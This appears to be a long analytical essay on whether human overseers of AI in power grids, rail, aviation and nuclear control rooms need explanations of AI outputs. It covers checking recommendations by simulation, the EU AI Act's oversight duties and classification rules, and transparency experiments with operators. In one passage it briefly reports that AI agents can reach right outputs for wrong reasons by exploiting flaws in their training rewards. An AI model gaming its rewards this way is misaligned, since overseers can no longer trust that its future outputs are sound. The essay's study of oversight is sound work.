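Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a person with a single decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check this. If the system draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The drawing doesn't have to show how the system found the path.

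Finding a good substation layout, like finding a path through a maze, may mean searching a huge number of combinations, but testing a proposed layout takes minutes.

The check can show that a path crosses a wall, but not that the maze has no exit. It can also show that a layout breaks the N−1 rule, but not that no safe layout exists, so simulating one failed alternative can't confirm the assistant's report that only cutting off customers will save the line. Nor can simulating one layout show that it is the best. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI recommends the nearest. They expect that drawing the path to that exit would help little, while drawing the shortest path to each exit would let a person compare them. GridOptions' table of alternative plans allows a similar comparison, though only among the plans that the search found.

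According to Fok and Weld, an AI system's explanation can mislead an overseer in two ways. The system may give a plausible reason for a wrong recommendation. "Strong wind and an outage are overloading the line" could accompany a bad grid layout as easily as a good one. The recommendation may also be right although the explanation is wrong, and an operator who rejects the layout for that reason loses a sound remedy. An explanation sometimes exposes an obvious flaw, as when a system for diagnosing lung cancer highlights something outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think such cases are rare.

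Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, people given AI explanations clearly did better than either people or the AI alone, and these were the same five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation made verification possible. This match is weaker support for their theory than it appears, because they devised the theory to explain results they already knew.

### The argument from medicine

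Medicine provides a broader argument for relying on tested results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism remains uncertain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed the theory was false. On this view, doctors should use an AI system if careful tests show that it is accurate at a specific task, and patients may die if doctors choose a less accurate model because it is easier to understand.

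*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports several authors' suggestion that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice", and defends the value of interpretability against this charge.

The argument from accuracy has the same gap as calibrated trust when it is applied to oversight. A good test result may justify installing the substation assistant, but it doesn't show whether the layout on the screen is faulty. Those who argue from accuracy also accept that each system should be used only for tasks on which it has been validated.

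Grids also differ from medicine because engineers understand the physics of power flow far better than doctors understand many diseases. A grid company can therefore insist on knowing why a layout is safe. It can get much of the answer from the grid simulator, and the operator may never need to know why the AI chose that layout.

### Where checking fails

A simulator cannot expose an error in the data if the assistant has used the same data. If both read from a database that lists an open switch as closed, the assistant will design a layout for a grid with that switch closed, and the simulator will test the layout on the same incorrect grid. NESO considers it critical to align the network models behind different control-room tools so that their results are consistent. That is sensible, but it also means that the same error can affect all the tools.

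The 2006 blackout involved a similar problem. The protective devices at the two ends of the critical line had different settings, and E.ON's dispatchers did not know this. If they had run a simulation with only the settings at their own end, the result might have looked safe even with a current high enough for the device at the other end to disconnect the line.

An explanation calculated from false data has the same problem. As with the stuck wind sensor, an overseer needs a second source of information to detect the fault.

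The simulator may also fail to find a solution to a power-flow calculation. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) warns that this does not prove that the proposed state is physically impossible. Missing data, a wrong description of the connections or mixed-up units can also cause the failure. An operator who rejects a layout whenever a run fails will sometimes discard a good one.

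Simplified calculations add another risk. NESO reports that a fast approximation called DC power flow is good enough to optimise the grid against overheating lines, while existing methods that use the fuller AC calculation are too slow for planning within a day. The approximation ignores voltage problems, so the search may find layouts that pass only because voltage wasn't checked. TenneT reduces this risk by checking the final plans with its regular simulator. Running the full calculation on a few finished plans is much faster than running it on every candidate.

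*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use AI agents, notes that agents can produce right outputs for wrong reasons, for example by exploiting a flaw in how their training rewarded them. Users therefore need to review both an agent's outputs and how it reached them. A wrong reason does no harm today if the layout is safe, but it gives engineers less basis for expecting the next layout to be safe. This is a good argument for examining how an agent works before giving it more freedom, but it doesn't help the operator who has to decide by 16:50.

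Forecasts are harder to check than switching. A simulator can calculate what strong wind would do to the lines, but not whether the wind will blow. Koster and colleagues suggest that operators planning the next day take two forecasts that disagree and test the plans made for each forecast under the other. If one plan works under both, nobody has to know which forecast is right or how the AI produced it. If no plan does, the operator has to decide which forecast to believe, and knowing, for instance, that one used older weather data would help.

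Long plans are subject to this uncertainty and also take a lot of calculation to test. On the same invented grid, testing a 24-hour plan under four forecasts, with everything in service and after the loss of any single component, takes 19,296 calculations, or more than two and a half hours. An operator can do that the evening before. But if the AI revises its plan as conditions change, the plan it follows in the morning may differ from the one the operator tested, and each revision needs a new check.

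An operator may not have time to check even short plans. A railway dispatcher who gets new recommendations every minute can't set up a simulation for each set, though software could test them before they reach the screen. Without such testing, the dispatcher has to choose between checking a few recommendations thoroughly and glancing at all of them, and reading explanations would use up the same minute.

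The case for knowing the system's reasons is strongest when the operator and the AI have different information. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) describe a person who knows something that, combined with the system's information, would show that its advice is terrible. Without access to that information, the person cannot combine it with what they know.

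For example, the assistant might reject the simplest layout because a sensor shows a transformer is overheating, and recommend a more complicated one. The operator knows that a crew is working where the complicated layout requires switching. The simulator contains only the transformer's normal rating, so the simple layout passes its check, and the operator chooses it. If the assistant had displayed "avoids the transformer because of high temperature", the operator would have known both layouts were bad. The operator could easily have missed the temperature itself, which was one reading among thousands.

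Engineers could prevent this particular mistake by adding the temperature to the simulator, but only if they foresaw the problem. Knowing the system's reasons is therefore sometimes the only practical way to catch bad advice before a deadline. This is much weaker than the argument's general requirement that an AI system be explainable in order to be overseen.

### Finding out how an opaque model decides

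When reasons do matter, people can sometimes get them without an explanation method. Engineers can choose a model simple enough to follow, or divide the decision into levels. Mussi and colleagues give the example of an instruction to reduce the load in one region by 20%, followed by the steps to achieve it, such as starting local generators. The operator can see what each step is for, even if a complicated model chose it.

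Another approach is distillation, in which engineers train a simple model to imitate a complicated one. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) applies distillation to AI that changes the connections in a grid, on the grounds that operators must be able to audit the AI's recommendations. If a company uses the simple model to make the recommendations, it no longer has an opaque model to explain. But if it keeps the complicated model and uses the simple one only for explanations, those explanations may be wrong in the ways Rudin described.

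Operators can also change an input and run the model again, or watch it for months and learn where it goes wrong. A defender of the argument could call anything they learn this way an explanation. The premise would then be true, but it would mean only that people have to learn about a model somehow, not that a grid company needs to put SHAP values on the screen. An explanation also may not reveal the real reasons for a model's output, particularly if a language model writes it.

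Many overseers may need information about what an AI system does rather than how it works internally. In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) examined 236 articles, 48 of them in depth, as part of research on AI for air traffic control and other safety-critical jobs. They concluded that developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end users need it about the model's results or behaviour.

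### Will overseers use the explanations?

Experiments on whether people use explanations to catch errors have had mixed results so far. The main worry is that an explanation makes people accept more of a system's advice, both good and bad. Fok and Weld's theory suggests addressing this by designing explanations that make the advice easier to check. They expect that even a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze would save enough effort to help.

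The substation assistant could display "worst case: if line 7 fails, the neighbouring line reaches 98%". The operator would then know to simulate that failure first. If the simulation gave 108%, the operator could reject the layout at once. If it confirmed the 98%, the operator would still have to test the other failures, because the assistant might have missed a worse one.

### Operator and AI as one system

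The four premises concern one overseer and one output at a time. Mussi, Leyli-abadi and their colleagues in AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project on AI in power, rail and air traffic, instead treat the operator and the AI as a single system whose performance depends on how well both learn and work together. On this view, an explanation that doesn't change today's decision may still be worthwhile if it improves the operator's decisions next month.

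Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that operators need four mental models: of the network, of the AI's abilities and limits, of their own strengths and weaknesses, and of how their decisions affect those of other people. The framework includes four kinds of support that an AI system can give them. At the grid operator's desk, they might look like this:

| Support | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
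| Transparency | Gives advice that people can understand | Shows that a simpler layout would break the N−1 rule |
| Exploration | Helps the operator investigate | Compares a plan that the operator has entered with its own |
| Animation | Prompts the operator to think or contribute | Warns that nobody has used this layout before and asks whether anything speaks against it |
| Mirroring | Reveals patterns in the operator's decisions | Points out that the operator has rejected nine of the last ten plans involving three substations |

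Only transparency involves explaining the AI's advice. Mussi and colleagues object that simple explanations often require blind trust, and would rather let operators investigate for themselves. GridOptions so far mainly supports decisions and, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, does not yet directly address learning, trust or motivation.

Operators and the AI assistant should learn from each other, which the project calls co-learning. If an operator suspects that the assistant overestimates the effect of north wind, the assistant could supply past cases for and against this idea, and the operator could test it safely in a simulator. Operators can also learn a lot from results alone, as UK air traffic controllers did when they worked out which conflict warnings to doubt. Explanations are therefore useful for learning, but not strictly necessary. They are likely to matter most for rare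 faults, because operators gain experience of these too slowly.

The AI also learns from the operator's feedback, so the operator may need to explain decisions too. Suppose the operator rejects a layout because a crew is working at a substation, but records only the rejection. The AI might learn to avoid that substation even after the crew has left.

Coordination requires a different kind of information. When people and AI both make decisions, Leyli-abadi and colleagues want each side to know who is doing what, when and how. Poor coordination was the other main cause of the 2006 blackout, since E.ON told neighbouring companies very late that it had rescheduled the switching. The neighbours needed to know the plan in time to check it, which they could have done without knowing why E.ON had changed it. Coordination therefore requires transparency about plans, but not explanations.

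Mussi and colleagues also warn that people who only supervise automation become less vigilant and lose skills they don't use. An example from Fok and Weld shows why skill matters even to an overseer who catches every error. An AI system is right 10% of the time, and two people, Avery and Blake, can always tell whether it is right. When it is wrong, they solve the problem themselves. With the AI, Avery is right 82% of the time and Blake 55%, compared with 80% and 50% when they work alone. Explanations may help operators keep their knowledge up to date, but exploration can let them practice finding remedies, which seems a more direct way to preserve their skill.

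Much of this case still needs testing. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that AI4REALNET has defined 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for evaluating AI systems, along with ways to assess workload, trust and user experience. To test the claims about learning and skill, researchers would have to follow operators for months, because a single session can't show whether they improve.

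### Answering for the decision

The strongest argument that explanations are necessary is about accountability. Baum and colleagues imagine an automated hiring system that rejects April, a Black woman, perhaps because of her race and gender. If no person made the decision, there may be nobody to blame. The company could instead have Herbert, a human resources manager, make the decision based on the system's recommendation. But people are morally responsible only if they know enough about what they are doing, and Herbert may know that he is rejecting April without knowing that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he can be responsible for the decision only if he has an explanation of the recommendation.

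April's rejection may be wrong because of the reason behind it, whereas a switching layout is usually wrong because of its consequences, such as an overloaded line. The simulator can show these consequences to the operator. An operator who has tested a layout knows enough to answer for approving it, at least for overloads. Baum and colleagues claim only that explanations are often the most suitable way to make someone responsible. They also mention a rival account in which people can have meaningful control over a system without explanations.

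After an accident, investigators need to find out what happened. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* recommends that researchers who use AI for simulations keep the input data, settings, software versions and actual commands so that others can reconstruct the work. With similar records, investigators could reproduce a faulty recommendation and establish whether the operator could have caught it. Engineers may also need to know why the model failed in order to repair it, but they can look for the cause afterwards, with more time and better tools than the operator had.

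Some grid decisions do resemble the hiring case. If the assistant recommends cutting power to one district to save the rest of the grid, the simulator can confirm that the lines will hold, but not whether the assistant chose that district for an acceptable reason. A company could avoid the problem by setting the order of cuts in advance under a public rule. If it leaves the choice to an opaque model, the operator needs to know the model's reasons to judge whether the choice is fair.

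## What laws and regulators require

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must give overseers enough information to interpret the outputs. The companies can choose how to do this, and the Act does not require overseers to trust the system. These duties start in December 2027 and may not apply to much of the AI used in the control rooms of power, rail and air traffic.

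### What overseers must be able to do

The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For the substation assistant, the provider would be a software supplier and the deployer would be the grid company.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such ability could apparently omit this and still comply, as long as the deployer can interpret the output in some other way.

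An operator can interpret an output without knowing how the model produced it. To interpret "104%", the operator has to know that it is the line's expected load at 17:00 as a share of its rating, and that such forecasts are often wrong by five percentage points. The operator can learn both facts without SHAP or any other explanation method.

Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must deliver the system in such a way that overseers can do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

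| What overseers must be able to do | At the grid operator's desk |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that the assistant has no data on maintenance crews |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Still runs the simulator after a month of sound advice |
| Interpret its output correctly | Reads 104% as a forecast with a margin of error |
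| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Rejects the layout |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Stops the assistant from switching and takes over |

Overseers' ability to interpret a system's output depends on "the interpretation tools and methods available", which the Act mentions only as an example of what to take into account. Such tools might include a bar chart of SHAP values or a table of line loads. The stop function suits a factory machine better than a power grid, because stopping the software does not stop the current. For a grid, a safe state would have to include someone ready to take over the switching.

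These abilities mostly correspond to two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, epistemic access and causal power. Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator whose managers punish every rejection arguably lacks this authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

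One of the Act's stated purposes is to promote the uptake of "trustworthy" AI, but Article 14's only warning about the overseer's attitude is against relying on the system too much. The industry argues nearly the opposite, that operators must trust AI before they can work with it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI a right to an explanation. It does not give this right to overseers, and it excludes critical infrastructure. If a grid company cut off a district on an AI system's recommendation, the residents could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation.

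### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk

All these duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, and its second point covers AI "intended to be used as safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. These uses qualify because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and seriously disrupt society, according to *Recital 55*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs. A typical safety component is a system that monitors water pressure.

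The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the high-risk category for critical infrastructure narrowly. An AI system qualifies only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, so one that only informs people or makes operations more efficient does not. Assessors should also consider whether a backup would prevent harm anyway. The company using the system must also be one that its government has designated as critical under a separate EU directive, so the same software could be high-risk at one grid company but not at another.

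In the Commission's draft examples for electricity, AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk. AI is not high-risk if it warns a control centre of an impending outage so that operators can switch loads in time, or if it detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check. Anomaly detection therefore appears in both categories, and the draft gives little guidance on how to tell the cases apart.

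The substation assistant could be classified as high-risk or not. It supports decisions about load and grid stability, as in the Commission's high-risk example. But it only makes recommendations, and protective equipment already guards the lines, so a supplier could argue that the assistant does not directly protect anything. However, that equipment does not protect the people who lose power if the failure spreads.

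The Commission points out that a false outage warning doesn't cause an outage, but it does not discuss what happens when the system fails to warn. An operator who has come to rely on the warnings may not look for trouble when none arrives. The Commission assumes that other safety measures are also in place, and these would reduce the risk if they work. Article 14 names automation bias as a particular concern for systems that provide information or recommendations, yet the draft excludes several grid systems partly because they only provide information or recommendations.

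After the Commission published the draft, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely to assist users or optimise performance do not qualify on this ground. A supplier might therefore describe its assistant as a tool for using lines more efficiently rather than for preventing overloads. The rules may still apply, because the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property.

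The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. They will not be binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard regards them as a strong indication of how the Commission will classify systems.

If the assistant is not high-risk, the grid company still has a general duty under Article 4 to support its staff's "AI literacy". The July regulation weakened this duty, so companies no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. The EU rules for operating transmission grids, in force since 2017, may matter more. They require companies to simulate the loss of grid elements and to train and certify control-room staff. These rules apply whether a person or an AI system produces the switching plan, and they concern the plan's safety rather than the reasons behind it.

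### The gap for railways and aviation

Annex III mentions road traffic but not railways or aviation. AI in those two sectors can still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under EU product law and needs an outside safety assessment. Annex I lists the relevant product laws in two sections. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in Section A products, such as lifts. Section B includes civil aviation and rail systems. Articles 13, 14 and 26, like almost all of the Act, do not apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products.

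The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the sector laws. The European Parliament and Council expect those laws to include corresponding requirements "in due course". For aviation, the Commission must consider the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14, but not the part that contains Article 26, which requires deployers to choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority. The omission may make little difference for air traffic controllers, who already need licences and regular training, but the rules on licensing and training were not written for overseeing AI.

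DB InfraGO's dispatching assistant may not count as high-risk by either route. Annex III leaves out railways, and the assistant is hard to call a safety component because the signalling system prevents collisions. So a dispatcher who receives new recommendations every minute could have less legal protection against poor oversight design than an engineer who watches a water-pressure alarm.

In July, the Parliament and Council also moved machinery, including industrial robots, to Section B. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Under the draft guidelines, Annex III does not cover AI used in nuclear energy production, although it could cover AI in the electrical parts of a plant.

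### New dates and unfinished standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. The July regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay mainly on missing standards and on governments that had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

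Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and suppliers can keep selling copies of the same model. A grid company could install an assistant in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. It is unclear whether retraining the assistant on new grid data would count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

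The missing standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into technical requirements. If a provider follows a *harmonised standard* that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission has requested such standards in ten areas, including transparency and human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for writing them, fell behind schedule. In October 2025, they assigned the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

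The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). That left less than three months to deal with the comments and approve a final version. Luxembourg's official standards website, Portail Qualité, lists a finished standard for quality management, but lists the standards for human oversight and transparency as under development. DIN describes the oversight draft as not specific to any sector, so even when the standard is finished, a grid company will have to decide for itself what it means for a switching decision with a fifty-minute deadline.

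Even some people who think the Act is too strict criticize the delay. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

### Guidance for aviation, nuclear power and US infrastructure

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, covers explanations in much more detail than the AI Act does. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. EASA separates the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that pilots and controllers need during operations.

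EASA expects a company seeking approval for an AI system to first work out which of the system's outputs need an explanation. Each explanation should be clear, valid and suited to the task and the user's expertise, and should help the user judge whether the proposed decision is appropriate. The company should also indicate how reliable the output is. EASA doesn't prescribe a particular method for producing explanations, such as SHAP.

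Timing matters most in a control room. If a controller has 90 seconds to accept a new route but the reasons take two minutes to appear, the explanation might help an investigator the next day, but it would fail EASA's timing test for the controller. Article 13 of the AI Act does not mention timing. EASA also leaves open whether some outputs need no explanation, so even its detailed guidance does not treat explanations as necessary for all oversight. The concept paper is not binding, but in November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this work.

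Nuclear regulators have emphasized the consequences of failure more. In a joint paper in September 2024, the regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States classified uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. An AI system that helps schedule inspections therefore needs less scrutiny than one that could affect the reactor, even if both use the same opaque model. The regulators also advised companies to build on established principles of nuclear safety engineering. This approach reduces the harm a missed fault can do, while explanations are supposed to make people less likely to miss one.

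In the United States, the main federal guidance on AI for infrastructure owners is voluntary. The Department of Homeland Security published a framework in November 2024 that divides responsibility among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure owners and others. It encourages owners to monitor how AI systems perform and to share the results with developers. An overseer's records of rejected advice would help with this, provided they give the reasons.

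A year later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They list a lack of explainability as a risk, along with heavier mental workload for operators and the loss of manual skills. They recommend human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms, and warn against letting large language models make safety decisions. An owner who follows this advice would keep a safe way to run the plant without AI, even if the system has a panel that explains its outputs.

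The US standards institute NIST lists "explainable and interpretable" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 risk management framework, along with reliability, safety and security. NIST accepts that these can conflict. For example, a company may have to give up some predictive accuracy to get a model that people can interpret. NIST lets each organisation make that choice according to its situation, which a rule that overseers always need explanations would not allow.

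### Can anyone test compliance?

Suppliers of infrastructure AI will mostly check their own compliance with the AI Act before they sell a system. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to the European Parliament and Council. A supplier can easily document that it has warned overseers about automation bias, but showing that the warning worked is much harder.

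In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a mere duty to notify people, which a paragraph in the manual might seem to satisfy. They reject this reading because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the EU AI Act makes the provider responsible for addressing automation bias, although the provider controls only some of its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the grid company decides operators' workload, shift length and training. Article 26, which sets out the grid company's duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is plausible to read a similar duty into the article's requirements for competence and training,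 but a court might disagree.

Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the EU AI Act's focus on awareness. A lighter workload can make over-reliance less likely without making operators more aware of it, and an operator who understands automation bias may still approve a grid layout without checking it because two alarms are ringing. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore ask whether the law should require companies to reduce the bias itself. But the Act does not mention the opposite mistake of rejecting sound recommendations, and providers could respond to such a requirement by encouraging overseers to reject too many. The grid company would then bear the cost.

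Proving a violation after an accident would be difficult. One wrong approval is rarely enough to show automation bias, because an operator can also make a mistake after a careful check. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions in which the overseer worked, including the time stamps of decisions. Suppose an N−1 check takes 100 seconds, but the logs show that an operator approved a layout six seconds after it appeared and nobody had simulated it. An expert could conclude that the operator didn't check the layout properly, but couldn't tell from the logs whether the operator was too trusting, exhausted or under orders to hurry.

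Testing overseers in advance would give better evidence. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggested combining checklists with experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a place for both, and want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that the requirements change as psychologists learn more. A standard might include a checklist that psychologists have verified. Experiments could be the "gold standard", but Laux and Ruschemeier expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require something so expensive for every high-risk system.

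Suppose a grid company wants to show with 95% confidence that its operators catch more than 95% of a certain kind of fault. They would have to catch 59 planted faults out of 59, because operators who caught exactly 95% would get all 59 right less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). At ten minutes per recommendation, such a strict test would take about ten hours in a simulator.

However, operators could pass that test by rejecting every recommendation, so it would also have to include sound ones. If one in ten were faulty, the test would require 590 recommendations and take almost 100 hours. Planting faults more often would shorten it, but the operators would then be more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

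## Experiments with control-room operators

Most experiments on operators and AI compare a plain display with a more transparent one, or work with and without an AI assistant. They measure how well people understand the situation, how hard they have to work and whether they like the system. Few deliberately give people faulty advice and count how much of it they catch. The results mostly favour transparency, but there are exceptions. In a nuclear simulator, licensed operators noticed fewer problems in the plant when they had displays showing what the automation was doing. In a simulated chemical plant, people with AI support acted faster but knew less about what was going on.

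### Seventeen early studies

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed studies of agent transparency published between 2000 and the start of 2021. From 1,575 articles, they kept 17 that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. Nine had a military setting, usually with drones or ground troops, two were set in civil aviation, and one was set in nuclear control rooms. Twelve of the 17 used participants who were not experts in the job, mostly students or local people who took part for money or course credit. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

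The benefit of transparency depended on what people had to do. Participants judged an automated agent's proposals in six studies, supervised the agent and could take over in five, and only watched it in six. Performance tended to improve when people judged proposals or supervised, but there was less sign of a benefit when they only watched. In one study where they only watched, information about a robotic squad member's reasoning did little to help them spot targets around it. Mental workload rose with the extra information in only two studies, in one of them probably because people had more text to read.

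Judging proposals is the task closest to the grid operator's job. In one study, people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones as transparency increased, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious or more compliant. This is the best evidence in the review that transparency improves oversight. A similar study also found more correct responses as transparency increased.

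*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* illustrates how such experiments work. Participants managed a group of unmanned vehicles with help from an AI agent, completing eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level because of external information, such as the commander's intent. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

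The faults in that experiment resemble the substation assistant's lack of information about the maintenance crew. But an agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight keeps people alert to errors. No grid company would install an assistant that is wrong so often, and an operator who sees one faulty recommendation a month may read the reasons less carefully.

Results also depend on how researchers measure situation awareness. With SAGAT, they pause the simulation and ask participants what is happening, while with SART, participants rate their own awareness afterwards. In one study in the review that used both, transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

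Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, separately reviewed the evidence for the SAT model. Performance only sometimes improved from one level of the model to the next. One experiment found small gains in situation awareness and another found none. They concluded that it would be "premature" to regard the model as validated. A supplier who advertises a display based on SAT is describing how it was designed and still has to show that it works.

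### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant's operation. In the first two, the automation consisted of many small devices, each responsible for part of the plant, such as controllers that regulate a temperature or pressure, interlocks that block dangerous actions, and programs that switch groups of components on or off in a set order. Much of this activity is hard to see on a traditional display. The transparent version showed it next to the components concerned and added displays for following the controllers and programs. The researchers also tried spoken messages about what the automation was doing.

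In the third experiment, automation carried out the operating procedures for the whole plant. Crews with the plain version had to work out what it was doing from readings such as temperatures and pressures. Crews with the transparent version had separate displays that listed the current step, any alerts, and the automation's past and planned actions. The results were quite different:

| Effect of transparency on | Automation of single components | Automation of the whole plant |
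|---|---|---|
| Noticing process deviations | Better | Worse |
| Achieving the goals of the task | Better | No difference |
| Responding to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Perceived workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better when messages gave the cause of a failure | No difference |

The last row includes some of the most direct evidence that reasons help professional operators. Crews rated their situation awareness higher when spoken messages gave both the equipment that had failed and the cause than when the messages gave only the equipment or there were no spoken messages. However, this kind of self-rating may reflect confidence. The messages also gave the causes of equipment failures, not an AI system's reasons for a recommendation.

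The drop in noticed deviations is more worrying for anyone who wants to add an explanation panel to a control room. Crews with the dedicated displays also checked system information less often, plausibly because they were watching the automation instead of the plant. In the first two experiments, the added information appeared largely where operators were already looking, whereas in the third they had to look elsewhere for it. A grid operator reading about the assistant's next three steps may likewise miss an overheating line.

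The experiments can't confirm this, because they differed in more than the position of the displays. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes what appears to be the third experiment, from 2009. The automation brought the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and the operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios. The operators were not used to automation that actively controlled a whole plant, and with more practice they might have benefited more from the extra displays. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should be cautious about assuming that transparency helps with this sort of automation.

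None of the three experiments measured whether operators rejected faulty advice. But noticing a deviation in the plant is much closer to oversight than answering a questionnaire, because a deviation may be the first sign that the automation is doing something wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning also used the 2009 data to look for the effect that Endsley calls the automation conundrum. They searched the performance data, videos and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening, and found 17 probable cases. After examining these more closely, they concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. Similarly, in a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect how people coped with failures, their situation awareness or their workload.

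These results are a reason not to treat the conundrum as a law, but they are weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The 2002 experiment was small, and most of its participants were engineers who worked alone. Jamieson and Skraaning also note that insensitive measures could explain the results.

A newer series of simulator experiments studies failures that are harder to see. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) gives examples: automation that pursues its goals without detecting that part of the plant has failed, automation that masks the failure from the operators, and automatic systems that work against each other. Operators face such situations one at a time in a simulator of a small reactor so that the researchers can find out which kinds of support help. These failures can occur even when the software has no fault, just as a grid forecast can be wrong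 because a wind sensor is stuck.

### Navigators and collision avoidance

A ship's bridge has much in common with a control room. Software watches the traffic and plans manoeuvres to avoid collisions, and a navigator has to judge whether the plan is safe. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 professional navigators to interpret the information from such a system in 16 traffic situations, with four levels of transparency. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness and did not affect their workload, but they took longer to understand the information. The researchers therefore advise care in time-critical applications.

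A navigator who sees another ship several miles away can usually take the extra time, but for a railway dispatcher who receives new recommendations every minute, slower comprehension could cancel out the benefit. The experiment measured how well and how fast people understood the system, not how often they would have rejected a dangerous plan.

The experiment was part of a doctoral project, and the thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, calls transparency "an important prerequisite" for safe and effective supervision, which goes beyond the evidence. The experiment shows that transparency improves awareness, but it doesn't rule out that navigators could supervise the system adequately without it, for instance by looking out of the window and at the radar.

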